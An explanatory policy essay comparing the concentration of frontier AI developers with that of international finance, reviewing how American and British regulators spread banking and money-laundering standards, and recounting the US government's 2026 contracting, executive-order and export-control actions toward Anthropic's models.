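# Frontier AI Developers and Their Home Governments: What Concentration Means for the Spread of AI Standards

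## Where are finance and frontier AI concentrated?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are few of them, and most have their headquarters in the United States or China. International finance is concentrated in a broadly similar way. Banks and investors trade around the world, but much of that trading goes through New York and London. Over several decades, American and British regulators used that position to set rules that most of the world adopted. Whether the American and Chinese governments could do something similar with rules for AI depends partly on how closely the concentration of AI developers resembles that of finance.

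A company that works across borders deals with both home and host governments. Its home jurisdiction is the country or legal territory where it is headquartered and whose government can give it direct orders. A host jurisdiction is any other territory where it sells its products or does business. For OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the United States is home and Brazil is one of many hosts. For a Japanese bank with an office in London, Japan is home and the United Kingdom is a host. Either kind of government may have leverage, which is the ability to change what a company or another government does by granting or withholding something it needs. Home and host governments have different things to withhold.

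A standard is a shared rule or benchmark for conduct, which may or may not be legally binding. Diffusion is the spread of a standard from where it was written to other governments or companies. Two bodies write many of the standards in banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards on matters such as how much capital a bank should hold. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, mostly from the G20 economies, to watch for risks to the whole financial system. Neither can make law, so their standards bind a bank only once national authorities put them into their own rules.

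For example, each November the FSB names the global systemically important banks, which are so large and interconnected that the failure of one could damage the financial system worldwide. It sorts them into "buckets" using a scoring method from the Basel Committee, and banks in higher buckets must hold larger capital buffers. National authorities impose this requirement, as the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) explains. The newest list came out on 25 November 2026. The French bank BNP Paribas moved up from the second bucket to the third, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 第一财经. This raises its buffer from 1.5% to 2% of risk-weighted assets. BNP Paribas will have to hold the larger buffer because its French and European supervisors will require it to, as their governments chose to follow the standard.

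### Finance: where the trading happens and where the banks come from

The best figures on financial centres come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel-based bank for central banks. Every three years it surveys the markets for foreign exchange and interest rate derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on future interest rates. Both markets are very large, and dealers in them trade directly with customers and each other rather than through an exchange. The latest survey, the *Triennial Central Bank Survey of foreign exchange and Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives markets* (2025), covers April 2025. The BIS published preliminary results that September and final results in June 2026.

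The BIS's *OTC foreign exchange market turnover in April 2025* puts currency trading at $9.5 trillion a day in its final tables, revised from $9.6 trillion. The country figures add up to $12.6 trillion because a trade between dealers in two countries counts once in each. Of that total, desks in the United Kingdom handled $4.7 trillion (about 38%) and desks in the United States $2.3 trillion (about 19%), followed by Singapore with 12% and Hong Kong with 7%.

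Trading in interest rate derivatives is even more concentrated. The BIS's *OTC interest rate derivatives market turnover in April 2025* reports daily turnover of $4.3 trillion in the United Kingdom, about half of the total, and $2.1 trillion in the United States, about 24%. Germany follows with less than 8%. The British share was 43% three years earlier, and the BIS's *OTC interest rate derivatives turnover in April 2025* (2025) attributes the rise to a surge in euro-denominated contracts. The United Kingdom hosts this trading even though it does not use the euro and has left the European Union.

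Dealers report foreign exchange trades to the BIS by the location of the sales desk, regardless of the nationality of the firm that owns it (BIS, *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025*, 2025). When a salesperson at Deutsche Bank's London office sells a euro contract to a Dutch pension fund, the trade adds to the British figure.

The FSB's list instead shows where banks are based, because each bank on it has one home country. The 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the year before. Eight of them, named in ABA Banking Journal (2024), have their headquarters in the United States. One of the eight, JPMorgan Chase, is the only bank in the highest bucket now in use. China has five banks on the list, France has four, the United Kingdom and Japan have three each, and Canada has two. Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland have one each.

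The world's most important banks are distributed very differently from its financial trading, and only the United States ranks high in both. The United Kingdom handles half of the world's trading in interest rate derivatives but is home to about a tenth of these banks. China is home to 17% of them, but trading desks on the mainland handle only about 2% of currency trading and 0.3% of trading in interest rate derivatives.

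### Frontier AI: models, companies and chips

AI has no equivalent of the BIS survey, so the usual figures come from researchers who work largely from public information. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses a dataset of "notable" models from the research organisation Epoch AI. For 2025 it counts 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

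OpenAI produced 19 of the year's 95 notable models, ahead of Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, produced seven, Elon Musk's xAI five and China's DeepSeek four. South Korea ranks third among countries mostly because of LG AI Research, which produced four models. Universities have almost stopped producing notable models, and companies on their own produced 87 of the 95.

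These counts are an imperfect measure of frontier development. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and a model can qualify because it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or is heavily cited by other researchers. Only the first criterion is closely related to the frontier. The University of Illinois, which is not a frontier AI developer, has three models in the 2025 tally, as many as Meta. The count also favours companies that release models often. Some models appear twice in the country figures, because Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. A model from a joint American and Chinese team counts once for each country.

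Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country. It is based in London, but its parent company is American, and Stanford HAI counts its research under Google in the company tally. That seems right if the question is who can give orders to the company as a whole. The British government can regulate what DeepMind does in London, and it has some leverage because the laboratory's staff and offices are there. It has no such authority over Google's headquarters in California, where the parent can decide what to fund, release or move. The BIS counts trading by the location of the sales desk, and counting AI research by the location of the researchers would assign a fair part of Google's output to Britain.

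Computing power is a second way to measure concentration, and arguably a better one, since a developer cannot reach the frontier without a great deal of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate of where AI chips went, based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself.

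An earlier estimate of China's share was higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) added up the performance of the known large clusters of AI chips and attributed about 75% of it to the United States and 15% to China. The two estimates use different and incomplete methods, one tracking chips across borders and the other locating the buildings that house them, so the gap between them is not evidence of a Chinese decline. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much about China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

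Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This violated American export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods abroad. The median would be roughly a third of all Chinese computing power, which implies a Chinese total of about two million H100-equivalents. That is about 12% of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million, so the two approaches give reasonably similar results. Even the high estimate for smuggling would leave China far behind the United States.

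Hosting AI chips, owning them and using them are also different things. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But most frontier AI developers rent the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. For one cluster in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI recorded that Oracle was expected to lease the machines to Microsoft, which would rent them to OpenAI. All three companies have the same home government. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the leading AI chips.

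### One index for both

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each country's share, with shares written as fractions. It is 1 if one country has everything and 0.1 if ten countries have equal shares. Squaring gives large shares far more weight than small ones, so even many countries with very small shares hardly affect the result.

The sum of squared country shares is 0.43 for notable AI models in 2025 and 0.20 for currency trading. The country counts for notable models add up to 89. The United States has 50 of these, a share of 0.562, which contributes 0.316 to the sum. China has 30, a share of 0.337, which contributes 0.114. South Korea adds 0.003, and the four countries with one model each add almost nothing. In currency trading, the United Kingdom's share of 0.378 contributes 0.143 and the United States' share of 0.186 contributes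 0.035. Singapore and Hong Kong together add 0.019, and all other countries combined add less than 0.005.

| | What decides the country | Top two | Joint share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trading, April 2025 | Location of the sales desk | UK, US | 56% | 0.20 |
| Interest rate derivatives, April 2025 | Location of the sales desk | UK, US | 73% | 0.31 |
| Systemically important banks, November 2026 | Headquarters | US, China | 45% | 0.16 |
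| Notable AI models, 2025 | Authors' institutions | US, China | 90% | 0.43 |

Dividing one by the index gives the number of countries with equal shares that would produce the same concentration. That number is about five for currency trading, a little over three for interest rate derivatives, a little over six for the big banks, and 2.3 for notable AI models.

The AI figure is the least reliable of the four. Stanford HAI's country chart covers only selected places, and its 89 entries include some double counting, while the dataset has 95 models for the year. Dividing by 95 lowers the joint share to 84% and the index to about 0.38, which still makes AI more concentrated than either financial market.

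There are at least two reasons to be wary of concluding that frontier AI is like finance but more concentrated, although the evidence so far seems to support that conclusion.

First, the index does not distinguish between two large countries and a single dominant one. Two countries with 56% and 34% produce an index of 0.43, but so would one country with 65% and many others with tiny shares. In the first case, two governments have to agree or compete, while in the second, one can more or less go ahead alone. AI looks like the first case when measured by number of models, but much more like the second when measured by computing power, where the United States leads China by seven to one and the index is at least 0.53. Revenue is also lopsided, as Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, revenue is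 a poor measure of reach for companies that give their models away, as several Chinese ones do, and the gap in what American and Chinese models can do is narrower than the gap in chips. It is probably best to treat the United States as the larger of two centres, though how much larger depends heavily on the measure used.

The second reason is that the rows of the table don't all assign activity to countries in the same way. The figures for the two financial markets use the location of the desk, while the AI figures roughly use the developer's home country. The bank figures also use home country, and they show finance to be rather dispersed. Ten countries are home to the 29 banks, and the United States and the United Kingdom together have 11 of them, or 38%. On this like-for-like basis, far fewer governments are home to AI developers than to big banks. Those governments also deal with fewer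 firms. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI together account for 43 notable models, whereas the BIS survey drew on more than 1,100 banks and other dealers.

### Marketplaces and homes of suppliers

New York and London are home to large financial firms, New York especially, but their trading figures are as high as they are mostly because foreign firms come there to do business. Sterling is on one side of only about 10% of currency trades, yet desks in the United Kingdom handle 38% of the market. Worldwide, 63% of currency trading is between parties in different countries. A French or Japanese bank that wants to deal with the largest pool of counterparties opens an office in London, which makes Britain a host jurisdiction for that bank. British regulators can then make the bank's permission to operate there depend on how it behaves.

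That kind of leverage lasts only as long as the firms want to stay, and trading can move quickly. Hong Kong's desks handled $436 billion a day of interest rate derivatives in 2019, $321 billion in 2022 and $84 billion in 2025. In the United Arab Emirates, daily trading rose from under $4 billion in 2022 to $68 billion in 2025. London has kept its position through many such shifts, which suggests that a deep enough market is hard to leave, but a bank can still close a trading desk abroad without moving its headquarters.

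The United States and China hold a different position in AI because they are home to suppliers whose customers are all over the world. A hospital in Kenya or a software firm in Poland that uses an American model does not set up an office in San Francisco. It usually reaches the model through an API, which lets its software send requests to a model running on the supplier's or a cloud company's machines. Stanford HAI found that API access was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models. The next most common was publishing the model's trained parameters with no restrictions on use. A customer who downloads such an open-weight model can run it without further contact with the company that made it.

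In computing power, the United States holds a position like London's in finance. It has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and foreign developers can rent computing power in them. The American government can set terms for these developers as a host because they come for something they need, much as foreign banks come to London. Most users of AI, however, live and work under their own governments, and a supplier that wants their business has to operate in their jurisdictions. The American government can give orders to OpenAI, and the Chinese government to Alibaba, but neither controls a marketplace from which it could exclude a Kenyan hospital's regulator or a rival developer in Paris.

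## How did New York and London spread financial standards?

American and British financial regulators control marketplaces of this kind, and during the 1980s and 1990s many other governments copied their rules, mostly without being legally required to. In *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), the political scientist Beth Simmons tried to explain why some of these rules spread easily while others met years of resistance.

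The theories available to Simmons fitted the facts poorly. In a "race to the bottom", governments compete for mobile capital by loosening their rules, so standards should have fallen as money began to move more freely across borders. Capital requirements for banks became stricter instead. In theories of international cooperation, governments agree on common rules because all of them gain. But some governments resisted the new financial rules because the rules did them more harm than good, and some gave way only under pressure. Simmons concluded that most harmonisation in this period came from unilateral decisions by the dominant centres, to which other jurisdictions then had to adjust.

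### The dominant centre moves first

A dominant centre is a jurisdiction so large in a market that it sets its own rules first and others must react. In finance, Simmons mainly means the United States, with the United Kingdom as its closest partner. When she wrote, the American stock market made up nearly half of the world's by value, and London had more than 550 international banks. Americans and Britons had chaired the Basel Committee for a total of 19 years since its founding in 1974, while no central banker from Germany, Switzerland, France or Japan ever had.

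Her argument starts with regulators in the dominant centre, who change rules for domestic reasons, such as protecting investors or making bank failures less likely. They can act without foreign agreement because their market is so large, and they will not reverse the change if others refuse to follow. The United States would lose more by giving up a rule it prefers than by trying to change other countries' rules.

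The new rule then changes what is profitable elsewhere. Other governments may have an incentive to emulate it if copying would benefit them or their firms. It might give their firms access to the centre's market, or reassure customers who would otherwise think those firms risky. But a new rule can also make it profitable to do the opposite. If the centre forbids its banks to lend to a certain country, a bank elsewhere that is still willing to lend there can charge more. Simmons treats these incentives as a continuum, with a middle range in which the new rule has little effect abroad.

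The centre's next step depends on how much the foreign response harms it. Harm that one jurisdiction's lax rules cause another is called an externality. If the externality is small, the centre can ignore governments that go their own way. If it is large, the centre has reason to spend political effort up to about the size of the harm. When the harm comes from one identifiable place, the centre can press that government directly. When the business can easily move to another lax jurisdiction, a deal with any single government achieves little, and the centre does better to build an international body that can monitor and punish many governments.

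These two dimensions produce four combinations, and Simmons illustrates each with one area of finance.

| | Others gain by copying | Others lose, or gain nothing, by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence harms the centre | Bank capital. Market pressure spreads the rule and the centre needs little political pressure. International bodies provide information and training. | Money laundering. Market pressure works against the rule, so the centre applies political pressure. International bodies monitor and punish. |
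| Divergence does the centre little harm | Accounting for share listings. Market pressure spreads the rule and the centre stays passive. International bodies are weak and mostly lend legitimacy. | Information sharing between securities regulators. Neither kind of pressure is strong, so little harmonisation follows. International bodies have little to do. |

Simmons points out that American dominance is the same in all four cases. The cases can therefore show how rules spread when there is a dominant centre, but not whether the rules would have spread without one.

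### Bank capital and the 1988 Basel Accord

A bank's capital is, roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks lend heavily to each other, and when one cannot pay, others may run short of funds. A thinly capitalised bank in one country therefore endangers banks elsewhere, which is the externality that worried American regulators.

Simmons traces the new rules to the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which many American mortgage lenders failed. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a common definition of capital and a formula for how much each bank should hold, based on the riskiness of its assets. They also counted commitments that banks kept off their balance sheets. The agreement immediately set off negotiations among the G-10, a group of eleven rich countries. In December 1987 the G-10's central bankers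 adopted guidelines based on it, which became the Basel Accord of 1988. International banks in G-10 countries had until 1992 to reach the minimum capital level.

That minimum was 8% of assets, weighted by risk. Loans to the governments of rich countries had a weight of zero, mortgages 50% and ordinary company loans 100%, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, $4 million for the same amount of mortgages and none for American government bonds.

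The standard spread beyond the countries that wrote it. The European Union used the guidelines as the basis for a directive that took effect in 1996. By 1994, all 129 countries in a BIS survey had capital requirements of some kind, and 92% reported a Basel-like approach with risk weights. Of the countries outside the G-10, 85% said they intended to implement a later amendment. Simmons acknowledges that these figures may be exaggerated, but takes them as evidence that governments wanted to follow the G-10.

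She argues that outsiders find it hard to judge whether a foreign bank is sound, so they look for signs that it is. Once the main centres had a clear capital standard, banks that did not meet it looked worse than before. The governor of Australia's central bank said in 1995 that countries outside the G-10 were under considerable market pressure to adopt the standard, because otherwise their banks might seem "somewhat inferior". The BIS helped through conferences and technical courses, without having to threaten anyone.

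Simmons considers market pressure far more important here than political pressure. This is plausible for most of the 129 countries, but her later examples are less clear. After the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia began phasing in the 8% ratio even though recapitalising its banks would cost an estimated 15% of GDP, and South Korea and Thailand adopted similar targets. All three were also asking the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for help, and the Basel standards came up in every discussion. A government that needs both foreign lenders and an IMF loan may adopt the rule to satisfy either one.

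### How the agreement put pressure on Japan, Germany and France

The other large G-10 members faced more direct pressure. In *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, Kapstein (1989) starts from a problem all bank regulators share. They want safe banks, but holding more capital is expensive, so a country that raises its requirements alone may lose business to foreign banks with lower costs. A common standard removes that disadvantage. On this view, the accord solved a problem for everyone involved, although the United States and Britain decided the terms.

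Simmons, drawing on Kapstein, reports that Japan, Germany and France accepted the Anglo-American framework with minor changes because they worried that their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. Before the bilateral agreement, a government that disliked a common standard could keep its own rules, but afterwards its banks could expect to have to meet the new standard anyway if they wanted to do business in those two cities. Its realistic choice was to help shape the standard in Basel or face one that the American and British governments had written without it.

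Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, agree that American market power was decisive but doubt that the accord was meant to benefit everyone. In their view, American politicians sought it to escape a domestic dilemma, and foreign banks bore part of the cost. Oatley explains the background in a later article. In the early 1980s the nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then could not service their debts. The rescue, run through the IMF, required $8.4 billion from the United States, which Congress agreed to pay in return for stricter capital requirements for American banks. The banks objected that this would put them further behind their foreign competitors, especially the Japanese. Congress then tied higher requirements at home to the completion of an international agreement.

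This history casts doubt on the first step in Simmons's argument, which assumes that the dominant centre changes its rules unconditionally and lets others react. If Oatley is right, American politicians would not adopt stricter requirements unless other countries did the same. The United States could still set most of the terms, but in the best-known of the four cases it did not act as if it could ignore its competitors.

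Japan is the best test of whether the accord was imposed, since its banks had the most to lose. Tamura (2005), in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, disputes that the Americans and British pushed Japan into an unfavourable deal, or that market pressure drove it. Japanese regulators had not enforced capital standards tightly before 1988, and their 1986 guidance had worked badly. The finance ministry then used the international rules to legitimise its own policies and strengthen its position at home. Japanese officials sometimes welcome this kind of foreign pressure, known as *gaiatsu*.

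The accord may have been costly for Japanese banks but useful to the ministry that supervised them. If so, Oatley and Nabors may be right about who bore the cost but wrong that the Japanese government simply lost.

### Why did American regulators want a common rule?

Simmons deliberately leaves the origin of the centre's rules out of her framework. In *Capital Rules*, Singer (2004) tries to explain it by looking at the domestic pressure on regulators, some of whom campaign for international standards while others resist them. He treats regulators as agents of elected politicians, who may intervene if banks start to fail or if domestic banks lose too much business to foreigners. Stricter rules help prevent bank failures but make it harder for domestic banks to compete. When both problems grow at once, no purely domestic rule will satisfy everyone, and an international standard becomes attractive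 because it also raises costs for foreign competitors.

American regulators were in roughly this position in the 1980s. The debt crisis had damaged confidence in the large banks while Japanese banks were expanding. Singer's account is mostly compatible with Simmons's, since Singer explains why regulators seek a common rule and Simmons explains what happens once the centre has one. But Singer's account implies that a dominant centre may do nothing for long periods, however much leverage it has, if its regulators are not under this kind of pressure.

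In *The Politics of Competition in International Financial Regulation*, Gadinis (2008) argues that regulatory coordination depends on whether the United States has a strong competitor and whether the market is centralised, as on a stock exchange, or dispersed across many countries. When American dominance is secure and the market is centralised, foreigners come to the United States, adopt its rules voluntarily and lobby their own governments to coordinate. If a competitor emerges in a centralised market, American officials keep barriers in place so that investors do not leave. In one case study, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, refused to let European exchanges put their trading screens in the United States.

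In dispersed markets, by contrast, the United States has little reason to coordinate unless a strong competitor threatens its dominance. A common rule then helps because it removes the competitor's advantages in every national market at once. Banking is a dispersed market, and the 1988 Basel accord is another of Gadinis's cases. On this account, the United States promoted the Basel standards because its dominance was threatened.

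These views are easier to reconcile if we separate ability from motive. The United States and Britain could press Japan because Japanese banks needed access to New York and London. They had reason to do so because Japanese banks were taking business from American ones. If its banks had faced less competition, the United States might not have sought an agreement, and with less power it might have failed to get one.

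### Money laundering and the limits of a threat

Money laundering means disguising where criminal profits came from. In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated it as a crime in itself. Lax rules abroad helped people profit from crimes committed in the United States. By the highest estimates, $100 billion in drug money passed through the American financial system each year.

Most other governments had little to gain from copying the American rules. Bank secrecy was profitable for Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg. Bankers in Liechtenstein complained that even a mild duty to report suspicious activity threatened the country's competitiveness. Some poorer countries also saw loose supervision as a way to build a financial industry. Secrecy became more valuable in the countries that still offered it each time another country tightened its rules.

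The United States first tried to act alone. The Kerry Amendment, part of a 1988 drug law, required the Treasury to negotiate with foreign governments so that their banks would record cash deposits above $10,000 and give American authorities information in drug cases. If a bank refused, the president could deny it access to the American clearing system, which banks use to settle payments with each other. This would be a very serious penalty for an international bank, yet the amendment achieved almost nothing. The Treasury opposed it, and there were fears that other countries would retaliate against American banks or that the threat would encourage foreigners to develop alternatives to the American system. Simmons adds that the problem was too widespread for this approach.

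In 1989 the United States and other industrialised countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which issued its Forty Recommendations the following year. Its members review each other's laws, and penalties for members that fall short range from a critical letter to expulsion. For several years Turkey was the only member that had not criminalised money laundering, and it changed its laws after the FATF sanctioned it. The FATF also pressured non-members. In 1996 it publicly attacked a Seychelles law that offered anonymity and immunity from prosecution to people who invested more than $10 million in approved schemes. By 2001 it was publishing a list of countries with seriously inadequate laws, including Russia, Israel and Panama, and urging banks to avoid doing business there.

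The results were modest when Simmons wrote. Almost all industrialised countries agreed by then that money laundering should be a crime, but few had copied the American requirement to report all cash transactions above $10,000. In much of Asia, money laundering was still not a crime.

The list complicates her distinction between market and political pressure. A small country may gain from lax rules as long as foreign banks will deal with it, but much less if they start to avoid it. By publishing the list, the FATF tried to create an incentive to emulate where there had been none. The incentives in the table therefore depend partly on what the dominant centres do, and a government could move from one column to the other without any change in its own economy.

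### Company accounts and shared information

A company's results can look very different under different countries' accounting rules. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange, it had to reconcile its accounts with American rules. For 1993 it had a profit of DM615 million under German rules and a loss of DM1.8 billion under American ones.

The SEC insisted on American accounting rules for any company listed on an American exchange. Foreign companies didn't have to list there, but many decided that access to American investors was worth the trouble. Veba, then Germany's fourth-largest company, adopted the American rules in 1996. Easdaq, a share market that began as a European Commission initiative, chose them too.

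American regulators did not much mind if foreign companies that stayed in their home markets kept their national rules, so they had little reason to campaign for change abroad. The International Accounting Standards Committee was trying to write common rules, but these had little credibility unless the SEC accepted them. The rules the SEC did accept were close to American practice. Simmons saw the committee as making mostly American standards look multilateral.

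Later events fit this part of her argument less well than the rest. The European Union required its listed companies to use international standards, and the SEC eventually accepted those standards from foreign companies without making them reconcile their accounts to American rules. Companies still had a strong incentive to converge, but once another large market had chosen a different standard, they did not always converge on the American one.

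Simmons's fourth case concerns securities regulators, who often need information from abroad to prosecute fraud. Foreign regulators may hesitate to share it because it is confidential, or because they do not want another country prosecuting their citizens. Since fraud did not threaten the American financial system as a whole, Simmons expected little harmonisation.

Regulators made more agreements to share information than she expected. By the end of 1997, American regulators had more than 90 bilateral agreements and similar arrangements, compared with 45 for Britain and 4 for Japan. Of the 49 countries whose regulators had such agreements, 21 had made their first one with the United States. As she predicted, the International Organization of Securities Commissions remained fairly passive. It provided model agreements and advice but did not enforce anything.

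Simmons says this case fits her argument least comfortably and that she probably underestimated the externality. The harm was moderate, and because it came from identifiable countries, the United States could deal with it easily through bilateral agreements. Regulators became more worried after the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995. Information that would have revealed its dangerous position was split between exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. In March 1996, 49 exchanges and clearing houses and 14 regulators signed broader agreements to share information.

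The explanation is reasonable, but it comes after the fact. Simmons acknowledges that it is hard to say in advance how costly an externality will be. If the only sign of a costly externality is that the dominant centre acted, the theory cannot predict when it will act. Bank capital and money laundering are more convincing cases because there were grounds to expect harm before the United States acted.

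### Why do poorer countries adopt the rules?

The Basel standards were written for large international banks, so their popularity in countries with small domestic banks is hard to explain. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020) draws on studies of eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. One of its examples is Iran, where the governor of the central bank announced in January 2016, three days after economic sanctions were lifted, that he would move quickly to implement the latest standards. He hoped to reassure foreign banks so that they would lend to Iranian banks and process their payments again.

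This is close to the mechanism that Simmons describes, but Jones finds other motives too. Regulators want a good reputation among foreign colleagues and pick up ideas from international policy circles. Politicians may hope to attract foreign capital, and large local banks may want to expand abroad. Some people in these countries therefore want the standards for their own purposes, much as the Japanese finance ministry did.

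Countries also have strong reasons to hold back. Politicians may want to keep control over who gets credit, small banks often object to the cost, and regulators may doubt that they can apply such complex rules. Very few of the regulators Jones discusses have adopted the standards in full. Some follow each new version closely, some adopt only parts of it, and others still rely on the much simpler standards of the 1980s. Ward (2002) argued that developing countries had little choice but to implement at least part of Basel II, the revision then in preparation, even though it suited them badly. The later evidence suggests that they had more choice, at least over how much to adopt.

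The dominance of New York and London cannot explain these differences, because all of these countries face it. Jones explains them by how each country is connected to international finance and by which domestic groups gain or lose from the rules. For example, a bank that needs foreign lenders has a reason to support the standards, while a bank with only local customers lacks that reason.

### Adoption and compliance

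A country formally adopts a standard by putting it into national rules, but it complies only if supervisors enforce those rules and banks change what they do. The survey in which 92% of countries reported a Basel-like approach is evidence only of adoption. In a study of how governments negotiated the 1988 accord, Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s without any enforcement mechanism, and that regulators "want to be seen to be enforcing" it. Appearing to enforce a rule can take much less effort than enforcing it.

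Japan shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a bank has $8 million of capital and $100 million of company loans, so that it just meets the 8% minimum. If $5 million of the loans will never be repaid, the bank should write them off, which leaves $3 million of capital against $95 million of loans, or about 3%. But if its supervisor lets it keep the bad loans on its books at full value, it can still report 8%. Tamura finds that Japan fell short of the spirit of the accord throughout the 1990s, and examines both this kind of forbearance and changes made to accounting rules in 1998 after politicians intervened. Market pressure did not prevent this, and Tamura puts more weight on weak domestic institutions and regulators' unwillingness to enforce the rules.

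*The Power of Delay* (Mitchell, 2021) also points to domestic conditions, linking how countries implement the Basel rules to the structure of their financial systems. Where companies get most of their money from banks, the government has a particular interest in protecting those banks, since their problems quickly spread to the whole economy.

Banks can comply fully with a standard and still defeat its purpose. The 1988 accord required banks to hold the same capital against a loan to a top-rated corporation as against a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. The start-up paid more interest, so banks had a reason to make the riskier loan. They could also package their best loans into securities and move them off their balance sheets, leaving the worse ones behind. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used for this kind of avoidance came to more than a quarter of the total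 assets of the ten largest American banks.

This weakens the most encouraging part of Simmons's theory, in which market pressure both spreads a rule and protects the dominant centre from harm. Markets can reward a country for adopting a standard, but outsiders cannot easily see how well its supervisors enforce it. The externality shrinks only if banks become safer, so a dominant centre's rule may spread to a hundred countries while the centre still faces much of the risk that prompted the rule.

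The dominant jurisdictions have not always complied either. The United States was the main promoter of Basel II but had not implemented it when the financial crisis began in 2007. The European Union helped negotiate the next version, Basel III, and then departed from core parts of it. Fear of looking badly regulated probably has less effect on jurisdictions this large, because international lenders can avoid a small country whose rules they distrust but can hardly avoid New York.

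## What can a home government make a frontier AI developer do?

A home government has more direct power over its companies than the American and British governments had over Japanese banks, which could have left New York and London. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and if either disobeyed a lawful order, the American government could fine the company or prosecute its executives.

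A government can order a company or its employees to do something or to stop. It can require a licence before a model, a chip or technical knowledge goes to foreigners, and it can limit where people with that knowledge may travel or work. It can test models before release. As a large customer, it can also attach conditions to its contracts, although a company can avoid these by turning down the business. In 2026 the American government used most of these powers on one company, Anthropic.

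The first dispute was about contracts. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government retaliated by putting it on a national security blacklist. The Defense Department did this in February by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That label can shut a supplier out of defence work, so a developer that refuses a condition can lose much more than the contract itself. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI took note of what had happened to its rival.

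### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation before the announcement, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) recounts that it then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

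The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was fairly mild. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

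All of this is voluntary. One clause states that the order does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because a compulsory permit needs a statutory basis and the order invoked none.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

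On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. From then on, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal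 and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon described a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's tests confirmed that less capable models that were already available could produce the same results. Anthropic is not a neutral source on this question, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

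The letter did not restrict American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that same evening. It could do this worldwide because the models ran on servers it controlled and customers had no copies.

Anthropic's staff then met with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the restrictions on Fable 5 had not changed. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back for users worldwide the next day.

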